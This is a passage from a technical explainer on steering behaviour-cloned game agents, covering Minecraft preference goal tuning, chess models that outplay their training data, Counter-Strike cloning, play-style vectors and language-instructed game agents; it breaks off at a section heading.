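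The encoder first turns an ordinary prompt, such as a reference video of someone chopping wood, into a starting vector, g_ref. The agent plays a few hundred short runs with this vector. The runs are then sorted into good and bad, by a person or by the game's own reward. In the main Minecraft experiments, the researchers kept 180 of each, paired them at random and looked for a vector g that makes the good runs more probable relative to the bad ones.

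For any run τ, let

R(τ) = Σ_t log [ π(a_t | s_t, g) / π(a_t | s_t, g_ref) ]

where a_t is the action the agent took at step t and s_t is what it had observed. R is positive if the new vector makes the run's actions more probable overall than the old one did, and negative if it makes them less probable. The loss is the average over pairs of

− log σ( β · [R(τ_w) − R(τ_l)] )

with τ_w the good run, τ_l the bad one, σ the logistic function and β a scale, which the researchers set to 0.6. This is direct preference optimization with a whole run in place of a written answer and a goal vector in place of the model's weights.

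Nobody needs a model of Minecraft's physics to compute this. The probability of a run is a product of the agent's choices and the game's responses:

p_g(τ) = p(s₀) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t, g) · p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The goal vector affects only the agent's choices, so when we divide p_g(τ) by the same expression for g_ref, the terms for the game's responses cancel, leaving exactly the terms in R.

Summing over steps also explains how such weak evidence can be enough, since each action indicates little about the goal but the evidence adds up over a run. Suppose a new vector makes every action 1% more probable in a good run of 200 steps and 1% less probable in a bad one. R is then about 2 for the good run and −2 for the bad one, and the logistic function gives a 92% probability of preferring the good run.

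The test runs lasted up to 200 steps, or ten seconds at VPT's speed. If the training runs were equally long, 360 of them amount to an hour of play. The labels carry at most 360 bits, less than one bit for each number in the vector. Training on so few labels can only work if the starting vector is already close to a good one.

The runs come from the agent's own play, so they include its mistakes. The researchers could also repeat the process with new runs collected using the tuned vector, and performance kept improving for up to three rounds.

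### What the averages contain

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 17 Minecraft tasks. The average relative gain was 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. They then changed the conditions, for example by moving the agent from plains to a forest or replacing its sword with an axe. With the vectors they had already tuned, the gains were 73.8% and 36.9%. These are success rates, in percent, for six of the tasks:

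| Task | GROOT | GROOT, changed conditions | STEVE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a bow | 77.4 → 85.8 | 77.4 → 90.6 | 88.9 → 97.8 |
| Mining obsidian | 42.0 → 57.2 | 4.2 → 8.2 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| Hunting | 31.2 → 39.8 | 20.8 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 1.0 |
| Enchanting | 15.0 → 18.4 | 19.4 → 21.8 | 0 → 0 |
| Making a crafting table | 5.4 → 14.6 | 6.0 → 18.4 | 4.0 → 9.6 |
| Using flint | 1.2 → 7.4 | 1.2 → 5.8 | 73.6 → 76.6 |

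The averages make the gains look larger than they typically were. GROOT's success rate on the flint task rose by 517%, but the agent still fails more than nine times in ten. Without that task, GROOT's average gain falls from 72% to 44%, and its median gain over all 17 tasks is 34%. STEVE-1's median gain is 30%, excluding two tasks where the relative gain is undefined because its success rate was zero before and after tuning. Its success rate at hunting fell by two thirds after tuning.

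Even so, nearly every task improved, and some by a lot in absolute terms. GROOT's score for collecting dirt rose from 27.0 to 62.8. For wood collection, the researchers tuned five different starting prompts, and each ended up outperforming the best prompt that people had found, so the gains don't just make up for badly chosen prompts.

The choice of tasks favored the method. Zhao and colleagues discarded tasks on which the agents never succeeded and some that were too easy, and they left out building because the game gives no reward for it. They acknowledge that the policy must sometimes succeed for there to be successful runs to prefer. STEVE-1's two zeros are an example, since an agent that never succeeds at enchanting produces no such runs.

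The same limit applies to robots. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) changes a frozen robot policy by adding fixed offsets to its internal action representations. The paper derives how much this shifts the probability of each motion, and a motion that starts with zero probability stays at zero however strong the steering is.

### Why bad runs help

Zhao and colleagues also tried discarding the bad runs and imitating only the good ones on four GROOT tasks, with twice as many good runs to keep the total amount of data the same. When they tuned only the goal vector, three of the four results got worse. Success at mining obsidian fell from 42.0% to 18.2%, whereas the preference loss raised it to 57.2%. Tuning all the weights on good runs alone reduced obsidian success even further, to 15.0%.

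Their explanation is that good examples don't show which behavior to avoid. Most of a good run is walking and looking around, and bad runs contain many of the same steps. As a hypothetical example, a new vector might make 190 such steps 1% more probable and the 10 steps that mine the obsidian 10% less probable. The log-probability of the good run would rise by about 1.9 for the ordinary steps and fall by about 1.1 for the mining. Cloning would therefore favor the new vector, even though it makes the agent worse at the task.

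The run can be compared with a bad one that has the same 190 ordinary steps and 10 others that the vector doesn't affect. The gain of 1.9 appears in both runs and cancels, leaving only the drop of 1.1, so the preference loss penalizes the vector. Bad runs act as a control group, which matters more when few actions are decisive and most are routine.

This may be one reason imitating the best runs only partly aligned the Bleeding Edge agent. Imitation did help in that experiment, though. The runs were short and direct, and going left differs from going right for much of the way, so less of a good run was irrelevant to the preference.

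The choice of preference loss also matters. Zhao and colleagues tried two other preference losses on six GROOT tasks, and both improved most results. But one, SLiC-HF, lowered the success rate for mining obsidian from 42.0% to 34.4%.

### 512 numbers or 86 million

A developer can also use the same loss to tune the whole policy instead of just the goal vector. In GROOT's case, the policy has 86 million trainable parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks, and neither was clearly better under the conditions used in training, although on a task that involves a stonecutter (a tool for shaping stone), tuning all the weights raised the result from 31.0% to 62.2%, while tuning the vector raised it to 44.6%.

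The order reversed when the starting positions and surroundings changed. On the stonecutter task, the fully tuned policy scored 21.2%, barely above the original policy's 20.0%, while the tuned vector scored 23.4%. The tuned vector also scored higher on the other five tasks, and its reported average advantage over full fine-tuning was 13.4%.

That figure is again relative, and it comes from small differences. Obsidian contributes the most, with the vector reaching 8.2% and full tuning 6.0%. With 500 test runs each, a gap of that size could be chance. The vector's win in all six comparisons is more convincing, because it would happen only once in 64 times if the methods were equally good.

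Overfitting is the likely cause. Training 86 million parameters on a few hundred runs from three scenarios can make the policy memorize details such as where a particular tree stands. A vector of 512 numbers can store much less of this detail, and the frozen policy learned to respond to such vectors in many kinds of terrain.

Some methods fall between these extremes and train a small set of added or existing weights. Three of them, with between 15,000 and 393,000 parameters, did worse than the goal vector on four of the six tasks in changed conditions, but all three did better on hunting. More varied data also helped weight tuning. A single policy tuned on all six tasks together did better than the separate goal vectors on three tasks and worse on the other three. The vector's advantage thus seems to hold mainly for small, narrow datasets, the case that matters here.

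A developer can also store a separate vector for each task, so tuning for a new task can't damage performance on earlier ones. When Zhao and colleagues instead tuned the policy's weights on four tasks in sequence, the final success rate at making a crafting table in familiar conditions was between 6.8% and 8.6%, depending on the method they used to limit forgetting. With a vector tuned for that task alone, the success rate was 14.6%.

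Improving short skills can also improve results on longer tasks. The researchers combined GROOT with a planner that breaks making an item into steps, and tested the combination on five wooden items of increasing difficulty. Tuned vectors raised the success rate on the hardest item from 37.8% to 64.9%.

### Human labels and a robot arm

Nearly all of these preferences came from the game. For a task such as collecting wood, a program ranked the runs by reward and took those at the top and bottom. Such labels are consistent and easy to produce, but a developer who has such a reward could also use it for reinforcement learning. Preferences are most useful when nobody can write the reward down. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2022 competition that set Minecraft tasks of this kind and had people judge the results.

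Zhao and colleagues ran one test with human labels. The task was to climb a nearby hill step by step, and people labeled 40 runs as good and 40 as bad. People then ranked the results, which gave each agent a TrueSkill score, similar to a chess rating. The original GROOT scored 24.8, the fully tuned one 25.4 and the one with a tuned goal vector 26.0, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9. In changed conditions the scores were 25.1, 25.0 and 26.0, in the same order, with uncertainties of about 1.2. The order is encouraging, but the gaps are too small to show that tuning helped. There is fairly good evidence that a few hundred judgments from a program can improve a Minecraft agent, but only weak evidence that human judgments can do the same.

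*Preference Goal Tuning* also applies the method to OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers tuned only the vectors that represent the words of the instruction, using 10 successful and 10 failed runs for each simulated tabletop task. According to the project page, this worked better than VLA-RL, which uses reinforcement learning, and about as well as GRAPE, a preference method with a more complicated way of ranking runs. Success rates rose even on some tasks where the arm was already reliable. On one task, the arm failed so often that the researchers had to adjust β to keep training stable.

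The arm makes small physical movements, which are very different from words or menu choices. But OpenVLA had already learned from instructions, so this is evidence about policies that already have a good conditioning input.

### Low-level actions or a missing input

A prompt can select a behavior even when the policy outputs low-level actions. STEVE-1 uses the same mouse and keyboard actions as VPT and inherits most of its skills, yet a sentence can make it dig instead of explore. Each action is weak evidence of a goal, which slows selection, but guidance can amplify that evidence, and a trajectory-level loss can sum it over hundreds of steps.

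A game policy needs both an input for the prompt and training data that connects that input with behavior the screen doesn't already predict. VPT with captions had the input, but the captions had little effect on its behavior. Text contains this connection from the start, but for Minecraft, researchers had to construct it. STEVE-1 used a month of relabeled play, and GROOT trained a new encoder and policy together. Once the connection existed, the prompt mostly determined which task the agent attempted. Preference tuning then improved an agent that was already attempting the right task.

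A developer may not always need a goal input, and can instead steer a diffusion policy by choosing the random noise that each action starts from. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small controller to choose this noise for a frozen robot policy. On one set of simulated tasks, success rose from about 20% to nearly 100% after around 10,000 samples of online interaction. *VLA Grounder* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to find instructions that a frozen robot policy follows more successfully, though some failures persist whatever the wording.

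The lack of an input also can't fully explain why the Bleeding Edge agent needed a day of play. When Zhao and colleagues tuned all of GROOT's weights and left its goal vector alone, training on the same few hundred runs still raised its success at mining obsidian from 42.0% to 62.2%. GROOT had an advantage because its prompt already specified the task. But its training also differed, because it changed the whole network, compared good runs with bad ones, and used information from every action instead of a single score per run. Trying a loss of this kind in Bleeding Edge would help separate the effects of the input and the training method.

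The goal vectors carried over from one place to another, whereas the preference for the right-hand jumppad mostly did not. But each vector covers a single task. Zhao and colleagues moved the agent from plains to forest and kept the task the same, so their tests don't show whether a vector tuned for careful mining would also make the agent careful in a fight, as a persona would have to.

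## Chess and Counter-Strike: learning from players of mixed skill

Skill, like carefulness, is a trait of the player rather than the task. A policy cloned from a large archive of gameplay imitates both experts and beginners, and whether tuning can select the experts' behavior depends on why the players differ.

### Modes and mistakes

Players may act differently because a situation has several good options, like the three jumppads in Bleeding Edge. Other differences may be mistakes rather than matters of style, such as a chess player leaving the queen undefended.

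Averaging across modes gives an action that nobody took. Suppose half the players steer 30 degrees left around a pillar and half steer 30 degrees right. An agent that minimizes squared error picks the x that minimizes

½(x + 30)² + ½(x − 30)²

which is x = 0, straight into the pillar. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, ran into this with an agent for the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. When early versions had a choice of two paths, they steered midway between them. The researchers then divided mouse movement into 19 horizontal and 13 vertical steps and trained the agent to give each step a probability. Such an agent can put half its probability on left, half on right and none on the middle.

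Sampling from these probabilities preserves the modes, but it also reproduces mistakes as often as players make them. If players blunder on 5% of their moves, a perfect imitator does too, and it plays only 13% of 40-move games without a blunder.

A common remedy is to lower the temperature, τ, which changes the probabilities to

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the action probabilities are unchanged, and as τ approaches zero the agent always takes its most probable action. If 40% of players choose the best move and 30% choose each of two blunders, the agent plays the best move 47% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 90% of the time at τ = 0.1.

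The same formula suppresses less common behaviors. If 60% of players go left and 40% go right, an agent at a very low temperature always goes left. This is harmless if either direction works, but a developer who prefers right needs the opposite.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Chess is the game closest to text. Moves are discrete, both players see the whole board, and ratings measure each player's strength. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, without the board or the players' ratings.

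Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than anyone in their training data. This is a large gain for the model capped at 1000, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures.

The theory behind this result starts with what plain sampling can't do. Suppose k players contribute equally, and player i chooses moves with probabilities f_i. An ideal imitator learns their average, f̄, and because expected reward is linear in these probabilities,

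R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

At τ = 1, then, the imitator is never better than the best player. By the main theorem, at sufficiently low temperatures the imitator earns more than the best player if and only if always choosing the most probable move would.

Choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a vote. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and one player in ten knows the right one while the others guess at random. The right move gets 10% of the probability from the players who know it and 3% from the guesses. Each wrong move gets 3%. The right move wins the vote even though nine players in ten don't know it.

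Zhang and colleagues also examined where the gain came from, using 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

### When mistakes are shared

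Voting fails if players make the same mistake. If five of the nine guessers above chose the same tempting wrong move, that move would get more than half of the probability, and lowering the temperature would make the agent play it every time.

The model capped at 1500 didn't play above that rating. The researchers suggest that this is because its data were less diverse. In positions common enough to measure, players' moves varied less as the cap rose. The researchers think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets, and the comparison leaves out most midgame positions because they occur too rarely. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 also ended up at about the same level, so 1500 may be near the limit for a small model that isn't given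 the board position.

In a more controlled experiment, described in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned the language model GPT-2 on text that simulated experts wrote about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero.

Real non-experts often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. But a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two sources, a and b, their condition is

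E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well a source does on a given input and g is the probability that the input came from that source. In other words, the better source on a subject also has to be the more frequent one.

Text often meets this condition. Lawyers, for example, comment on the law more than other people do. Gameplay meets it less well, because someone who aims badly still has to aim in every fight, and the recording includes every miss. Players can avoid some weaknesses by choosing a different weapon or role, but they can't avoid aiming the way a writer can avoid a subject.

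### Selecting skill with a label

If the recordings include ratings, the model doesn't have to infer how good a player is. The original Maia, from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), was several separate models, each trained to imitate players in one rating band. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes the rating as an input. Each of 11 rating categories has a learned vector that affects which features of the position the network attends to. Maia-2 predicted 53.3% of human moves correctly, compared with 51.4% for the best of the older models.

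Its predictions also changed more consistently with skill. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose with every step up in rating. This was true in only 1% of positions for the separate models, which might predict the correct move at one level, a wrong move at the next, and then the correct one again.

A chess model called Allie takes the idea further. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, represent a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors:

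e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

A rating of 1750 is therefore an equal mixture of the two. The researchers had several versions of Allie play people on Lichess and estimated how strongly each one played:

| Version of Allie | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Samples moves, rating set to match the opponent | 1134 | 2136 |
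| Always plays the most probable move, rating set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Samples with search, rating set to match the opponent | 1196 | 2528 |

The rating input could make Allie play almost exactly at a beginner's level, but not at a grandmaster's. Recordings show the moves that experts chose but not the calculation behind them. Against the strongest players, choosing the most probable move gained about 120 points and still left Allie 240 short. Search, which examines possible continuations before each move, closed the gap. It used about 50 simulations per move on average, with more in positions where a person would think longer.

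Later chess models also take this kind of input. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes the same sort of blend in that model. *UniMaia* (2026) conditions a pretrained chess policy on prompts in ordinary language.

#### What a weak setting still knows

A chess model set to a low rating might encode less information about a position, or it might encode the same information and not use it to choose a move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb*, using more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state. The classifiers' accuracy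 averaged 96% and hardly varied with the rating setting.

They then retrained only the network's last layer to produce the move that Maia-2 already finds at its highest rating setting. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The figure applies only to positions the model was known to be able to solve, so it doesn't measure general playing strength, but it is good evidence that a cloned model can contain skill it doesn't use. Tang and colleagues had found that an overall evaluation of the position becomes easier to read at higher settings, so some judgments may change with the rating even if the basic facts don't.

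The researchers trained a separate last layer for each concept, and each layer lost much of its advantage on positions involving other concepts. The rating input, by contrast, changes play in every kind of position, because the model learned how ratings relate to play from millions of labeled games.

### Ninety-five hours of strangers and three of an expert

Counter-Strike recordings don't include a player rating to use as an input. In 2021, Pearce and Zhu collected 95 hours of play by joining public servers as spectators, using a script that followed whoever was doing best. They inferred the players' actions from changes in things such as position and ammunition. They also recorded 3.3 hours of play by one person in the top 10% of players, logging that person's actions exactly. Their agent chose its actions 16 times a second from a reduced-size image of the screen.

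They tested it in deathmatch, a mode where players score by eliminating opponents and return after dying. The opponents were either the game's own medium-difficulty bots or people:

| Player | Kills per minute, against bots | Kills per death, against bots | Kills per minute, against people | Kills per death, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, public data only | 2.23 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
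| Agent, then tuned on expert data | 3.72 | 2.09 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| Person who rarely plays games | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Casual gamer | 3.51 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Strong Counter-Strike player | 7.80 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

The expert data raised the agent from the level of someone who rarely plays to roughly that of a casual gamer. Each human row is one person playing for ten minutes per setting. The researchers extrapolated that an agent without pretraining on the public data would need about 20 hours of expert play to match what the pretrained agent achieved with two.

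The expert recordings differed from the public ones in more than skill, so tuning on them may not have simply selected a skilled player from a mixture. Their action labels were accurate, the picture matched what the agent would see, and the expert used only the actions available to the agent. Some recordings were made at half speed. The agent's routes around the map also became similar to the expert's, so tuning taught it where this particular person went as well as how to play better. The tuned agent still played far below the level of a strong player.

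Narrowing the training data before tuning also helped. An agent trained only on sequences with one rifle, 28% of the public data, did better than one trained on everything. The researchers think other weapons call for different habits, since snipers, for example, move less and aim differently. If so, the full dataset gave worse results because different kinds of competent play interfered with each other, not because it contained mistakes.

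Filtering recorded games by score can have a large effect on the cloned agent. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, cloned players of the arcade game Q\*bert. Training on only the top 5% of recorded games took the agent from barely better than random play to over 20% of the human score. But an agent cloned from a high-scoring player can still score poorly. On one task in the shooter Doom, three people all achieved the maximum score, and agents cloned separately from each of them averaged from 4 to 11 points, compared with about 21 for the people.

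### When the most likely button is no button

A lower temperature removed mistakes in chess, but Pearce and Zhu found that its effect on their Counter-Strike agent depended on the action. Sampling made movement jerky, so they had the agent always take its most probable movement. They still sampled firing, jumping and reloading, because the probability of each at any particular moment rarely exceeded 50% and the agent would otherwise rarely have done them.

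Suppose every player fires once in a certain second, and the shot is equally likely to come at any of the agent's 16 decisions in that second. An agent that can't tell how much of the second has passed learns to fire with a probability of about 1 in 16 at each decision. Waiting is always its most probable action, so at a low temperature it never fires, even though every player did. Sampling gives the right average rate but not the right timing, and the agent fires no shot in 36% of such seconds.

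This problem doesn't arise in chess because a player can't choose to wait. Each move is also a complete decision, so a vote among players compares whole choices. With a controller, players who agree on what to do can still split their votes over when to do it. Kanervisto and colleagues likewise found that sampling worked better than always choosing the most probable action.

Players also share some timing errors. People take time to react, so a recording pairs each action with a slightly later frame than the one that prompted it. When Kanervisto and colleagues moved the actions back by five frames, or 83 milliseconds, scores rose substantially in three of the five Atari games they tested. Taking a vote among the players could not have corrected this delay, because they all reacted late.

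The direct comparisons of sampling methods in these real-time games are several years old, but recent chess research supports the concern about shared errors. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) tests a model that also receives clock information. It predicted human moves 1.34 percentage points more accurately than Maia-3 overall, and 4.92 points more accurately when players were almost out of time. The comparison is uneven because Maia-3's training data exclude moves made under time pressure. Shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points. Hurried players' moves therefore seem to shift in a common direction, since knowing about the clock would not help much in predicting random errors. Where these shared moves are mistakes, a lower temperature would reinforce them.

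### Counting weak evidence

Without a rating or another label, tuning has to infer the wanted type of player from the examples. The five strong examples in the earlier Bayesian calculation multiplied the odds by 3⁵ = 243. A short clip of someone walking down a corridor is much weaker evidence. If it is only 1.05 times as likely under the wanted type as under the alternatives, the number of clips needed for the same effect is

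n = ln 243 / ln 1.05 ≈ 113

These have to be 113 independent clips. Neighboring frames from one corridor repeat much of the same evidence.

Chess gives a rough idea of the ratio in practice. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize 1,100 players by their moves. Given 800 positions, or about 20 games, it identified the right player 89% of the time. Going from 1 chance in 1,100 to 89% multiplies the odds by about 8,900, or roughly 1.011 per move. At that rate, matching the five strong examples takes about 480 moves, or 12 games. The per-move figure is a rough average for telling individuals apart, and a broad type such as "beginner" may be easier to recognize.

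Tuning may fail to use evidence even when there is enough of it. When Tang and colleagues tuned Maia-2's rating vector on 20 games from a new player, the model's accuracy at predicting that player's moves rose only from 51.5% to 51.9%. They then trained the whole network on many players with extensive game records, giving each player a separate vector, before tuning a vector for the new player. With the same 20 games, accuracy rose to 53.2%. The network had to learn from a large dataset labeled by player that identity matters before a small dataset could be used to select an identity.

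*Robo-Saber* (2026) reports a similar result in Beat Saber, a real-time virtual-reality game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its agent is conditioned on recorded examples from a chosen player. With five examples from top players, the agent scored better than about 60% of people. With one example, it did worse than with none, perhaps because a single random segment may not represent a player's skill.

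Weak evidence is also easily outweighed. Suppose the 113 clips all come from one map, and each is 1.10 times as likely under "players on this map" as under the general mixture. Together, the clips would favor that explanation over the wanted player type by nearly 200 to 1. More clips from the same map would widen the gap, so variety can matter more than quantity, and LIMA's examples were varied.

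### Do play styles hold together?

For play styles to work like personas, a player's behavior in one situation has to predict their behavior in others. People do have recognizable styles. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learned a "style vector" for each of 47,864 chess players and 2,000 players of Rocket League, a fast soccer game played with cars. Each vector sets how strongly a player draws on a shared set of learned skills. Given 100 games, the method could identify the right player 94.4% of the time in chess and 86.7% in Rocket League. Blending the vectors of two chess players also created a new style.

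So a style is stable from one set of games to another, even with rapid controller actions. But a player can be identified without having a coherent character. They might be recognizable from a dozen unrelated habits, like a favorite opening and a weakness in endgames, and knowing one wouldn't help predict the rest. A more direct test of coherence would learn a style vector only from a player's attacking play, then check how well it predicts their defense.

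Skill is the trait most likely to pass a test of this kind, since changing one rating shifts a chess model's play across the whole game. But results from Jiao and colleagues suggest that when a model is tuned without using a rating, becoming competent at one chess concept doesn't make it competent at the others.

#### Changing a style and losing a skill

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, tried to give particular styles to capable agents that had learned by reinforcement learning, without copying people. They used only ten recorded episodes of each style. In the main experiments, the "human" styles came from other trained agents in simulated walking and running tasks. Changing the reward weights on staying upright, moving forward and saving effort produced four styles for each body.

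The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model to score the recorded style above the agent's own behavior. They then trained the agent online with that reward, which often made it lose skills it already had. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, the agent's score under the game's ordinary reward fell to about zero for two of the four styles, although the agents being imitated scored 105 and 115.

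They blame the unlearning on the sudden change of reward, and their method, ALIGN-GAP, makes the change gradual. It first subtracts the score that the original agent's actions would have earned in the same situations, so the reward focuses on what the agent hasn't yet learned. Then it mixes this with the game's own reward:

reward = (1 − α) · game reward + α · style reward

with α rising from 0 to 1 during training. On the same two styles, the agents finished within 1 and 7 points of the ones they were imitating. Matching a score isn't the same as matching a style, but ALIGN-GAP also ranked first in 10 of 12 comparisons that used the rewards behind each style.

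If tuning only reweighted styles the agent had already learned, the agent would change its style and keep its skills. This agent had never learned a mixture of styles, so tuning had nothing to select from and had to change the skills themselves. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a cloned agent's styles are coherent. It does show that ten episodes can be enough to specify a style when the agent can practice, and that the practice can destroy the skills the style was supposed to build on. Baker and colleagues suspected a similar loss in VPT.

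## Game agents with and without language instructions

Gameplay recordings rarely come with a description of what the player was trying to do. Several recent agents play many games with a single set of weights, and their developers have dealt with this missing information in different ways. NVIDIA's NitroGen has no language input, while Pixels2Play, Lumine, Game-TARS and SIMA 2 learned from gameplay with instructions attached.

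### A thousand games without a word

Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen, the agent from the earlier replay measurements, on 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. They used online videos in which the player's software shows a small gamepad in a corner of the screen and lights up each button as the player presses it. A separate network read the buttons from this display with 96% accuracy per frame. The researchers then covered the display so that the agent couldn't copy the button presses from it.

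NitroGen adapts the design of a robot policy and removes the part that processes language. The agent receives one picture and produces the next 16 actions, so it has even less memory than the Bleeding Edge agent. Adding earlier pictures didn't help, probably because the opening situation in such action games already calls for a particular behavior. The 30 test tasks also favored this design, because the researchers chose tasks whose first screen shows what to do, for example by showing a boss in front of the player. The results therefore show what an agent can learn from gameplay when it has little need for instructions.

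To measure how much this pretraining helps in a new game, the researchers held one game out, pretrained on the rest, and fine-tuned on recordings of the held-out game. They compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computation. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action role-playing game, the pretrained agent's completion rate was 52% higher in combat, 25% higher in navigation and 5% higher on tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so if the agent trained from scratch had completed 40% of each kind of task, the pretrained one would have completed about 61%, 50% and 42%.

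Pretraining seems to teach the agent skills that many games share. Dodging an attack or following a path looks much the same across action role-playing games, which make up about 35% of NitroGen's training data. The agent has to learn mechanics unique to one game from the new recordings. In a second test, on a dungeon game seen from above at an angle, pretraining improved results by only 10% on average across different amounts of data, and the researchers suggest that the game's mechanics and visual style were rarer in the training set.

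The missing language input probably doesn't explain the 5% figure, because the game-specific tasks also had to be clear from the first screen. It can't be ruled out, since a screen that is clear to someone who knows the game may be unclear to an agent that has never seen it. But an instruction such as "use the grappling hook" would help only if the agent could already use one.

### One sentence in a maze

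NitroGen and the agents that take language instructions use different games, controls and data, so comparing their scores would tell us little about the effect of the instructions. A cleaner test is to give one agent the same task with and without a written instruction.

Pixels2Play, from the company Player2, plays 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version as playing at the level of a novice. That version took no text, though control through prompts such as "play defensively" was already a goal. By January 2026, Yue, Salia and colleagues had trained an open version on more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players, parts of which came with instructions (*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, 2026).

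In one test, a game agent had to press three red buttons to open a door in a maze in the shooting game Quake. Without a text instruction, the agent often missed at least one button. With the instruction "press the red button", all four sizes of the model completed the maze substantially more often. Each model had only five runs per condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the instruction is the likely cause because nothing else changed.

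The researchers explain that skipping a button is only a subtle departure from what an expert does. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent takes 20 actions per second, so a minute of play contains 1,200 steps, and it presses each of three buttons with a probability of 50%. If an instruction raises this probability to 95%, the chance of pressing all three rises from 12.5% to 86%, but the average cloning loss over the minute falls by only about 0.0016 per step. Training can therefore produce an agent that predicts human actions very well but still fails the task.

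More generally, the most that an instruction c can reduce the average cloning loss is

I(a; c | o) = E[ log p(a | o, c) − log p(a | o) ]

where a is the player's action, o is everything the agent has observed and E is the average over the recordings. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero if the screen and the agent's memory already determine how likely each action is, which may be why players' commentary steered the Minecraft agent so weakly.

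### Who writes the instructions

Even before the current agents, developers had evidence that only a small share of recorded play needs a description. In 2020, Corey Lynch and Pierre Sermanet trained a simulated robot arm on recordings of people operating it without a set task. Most of the training used pictures of later moments as goals, much as STEVE-1 later did with goal vectors, and people described less than 1% of the recordings in words. One policy learned from both the pictures and the descriptions, so the descriptions only had to connect language with skills the arm was learning anyway.

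For Pixels2Play, a commercial vision-language model wrote the instructions after the gameplay was recorded, inferring from the recordings what someone could have told the player to do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that more than one instruction could fit the same recording. The model also received only about one frame per second, too few to follow a fight, so they prompted it for goals that take longer to complete, such as "move toward the skull gate". During play, the agent receives a default marker whenever a frame has no instruction. The agent can follow only simple instructions similar to those in its training data, which the researchers attribute to the data having too few instructions and too little variety among them.

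ByteDance's *Lumine* (2025) describes a more selective approach. Its 7-billion-parameter agent, built on a model already trained on text and images, first learned to imitate 1,731 hours of human play in the open-world game Genshin Impact, almost all of it without instructions. The researchers kept aimless wandering and confusing behavior in this data because they thought it would make the agent more robust. Afterward, the agent would pick up nearby objects, talk to characters and attack enemies, but it had trouble leaving what was in front of it to go to a particular place, a problem the researchers call behavioral inertia.

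To fix this, they looked for moments when players changed what they were doing:

- People labeled 165 hours of play with 38 kinds of activity.
- A small model learned from these labels and applied them to all the recordings.
- Where the label changed, GPT-4.1 received a four-second clip and the labels, and wrote an instruction or rejected the clip if the labels didn't fit.

This produced 200 hours of play with instructions, about 12% of the amount used in the first stage. After training on it, the agent completed more than 80% of short tasks, which lasted from ten seconds to several minutes and included some with unfamiliar goals. Choosing the transitions makes sense given the formula above. While a player is chopping a tree, the next chop is predictable from the screen alone, but when the player leaves to find a chest, an instruction adds information that isn't on the screen.

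Training on another 15 hours of recordings, for which people wrote out the reasoning behind players' decisions, enabled the agent to finish an hour-long mission by itself. These recordings amounted to less than 1% of those used in the first stage, and training on them took 64 GPU-hours, compared with 19,008 for the first stage. They are the closest parallel here to LIMA's thousand examples. In each thought, the writer explained what to do next in a mission whose skills the agent had already practiced. The recordings contained about 15,000 thoughts, with a new one every 3.2 seconds on average.

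#### Instructions that come before the action

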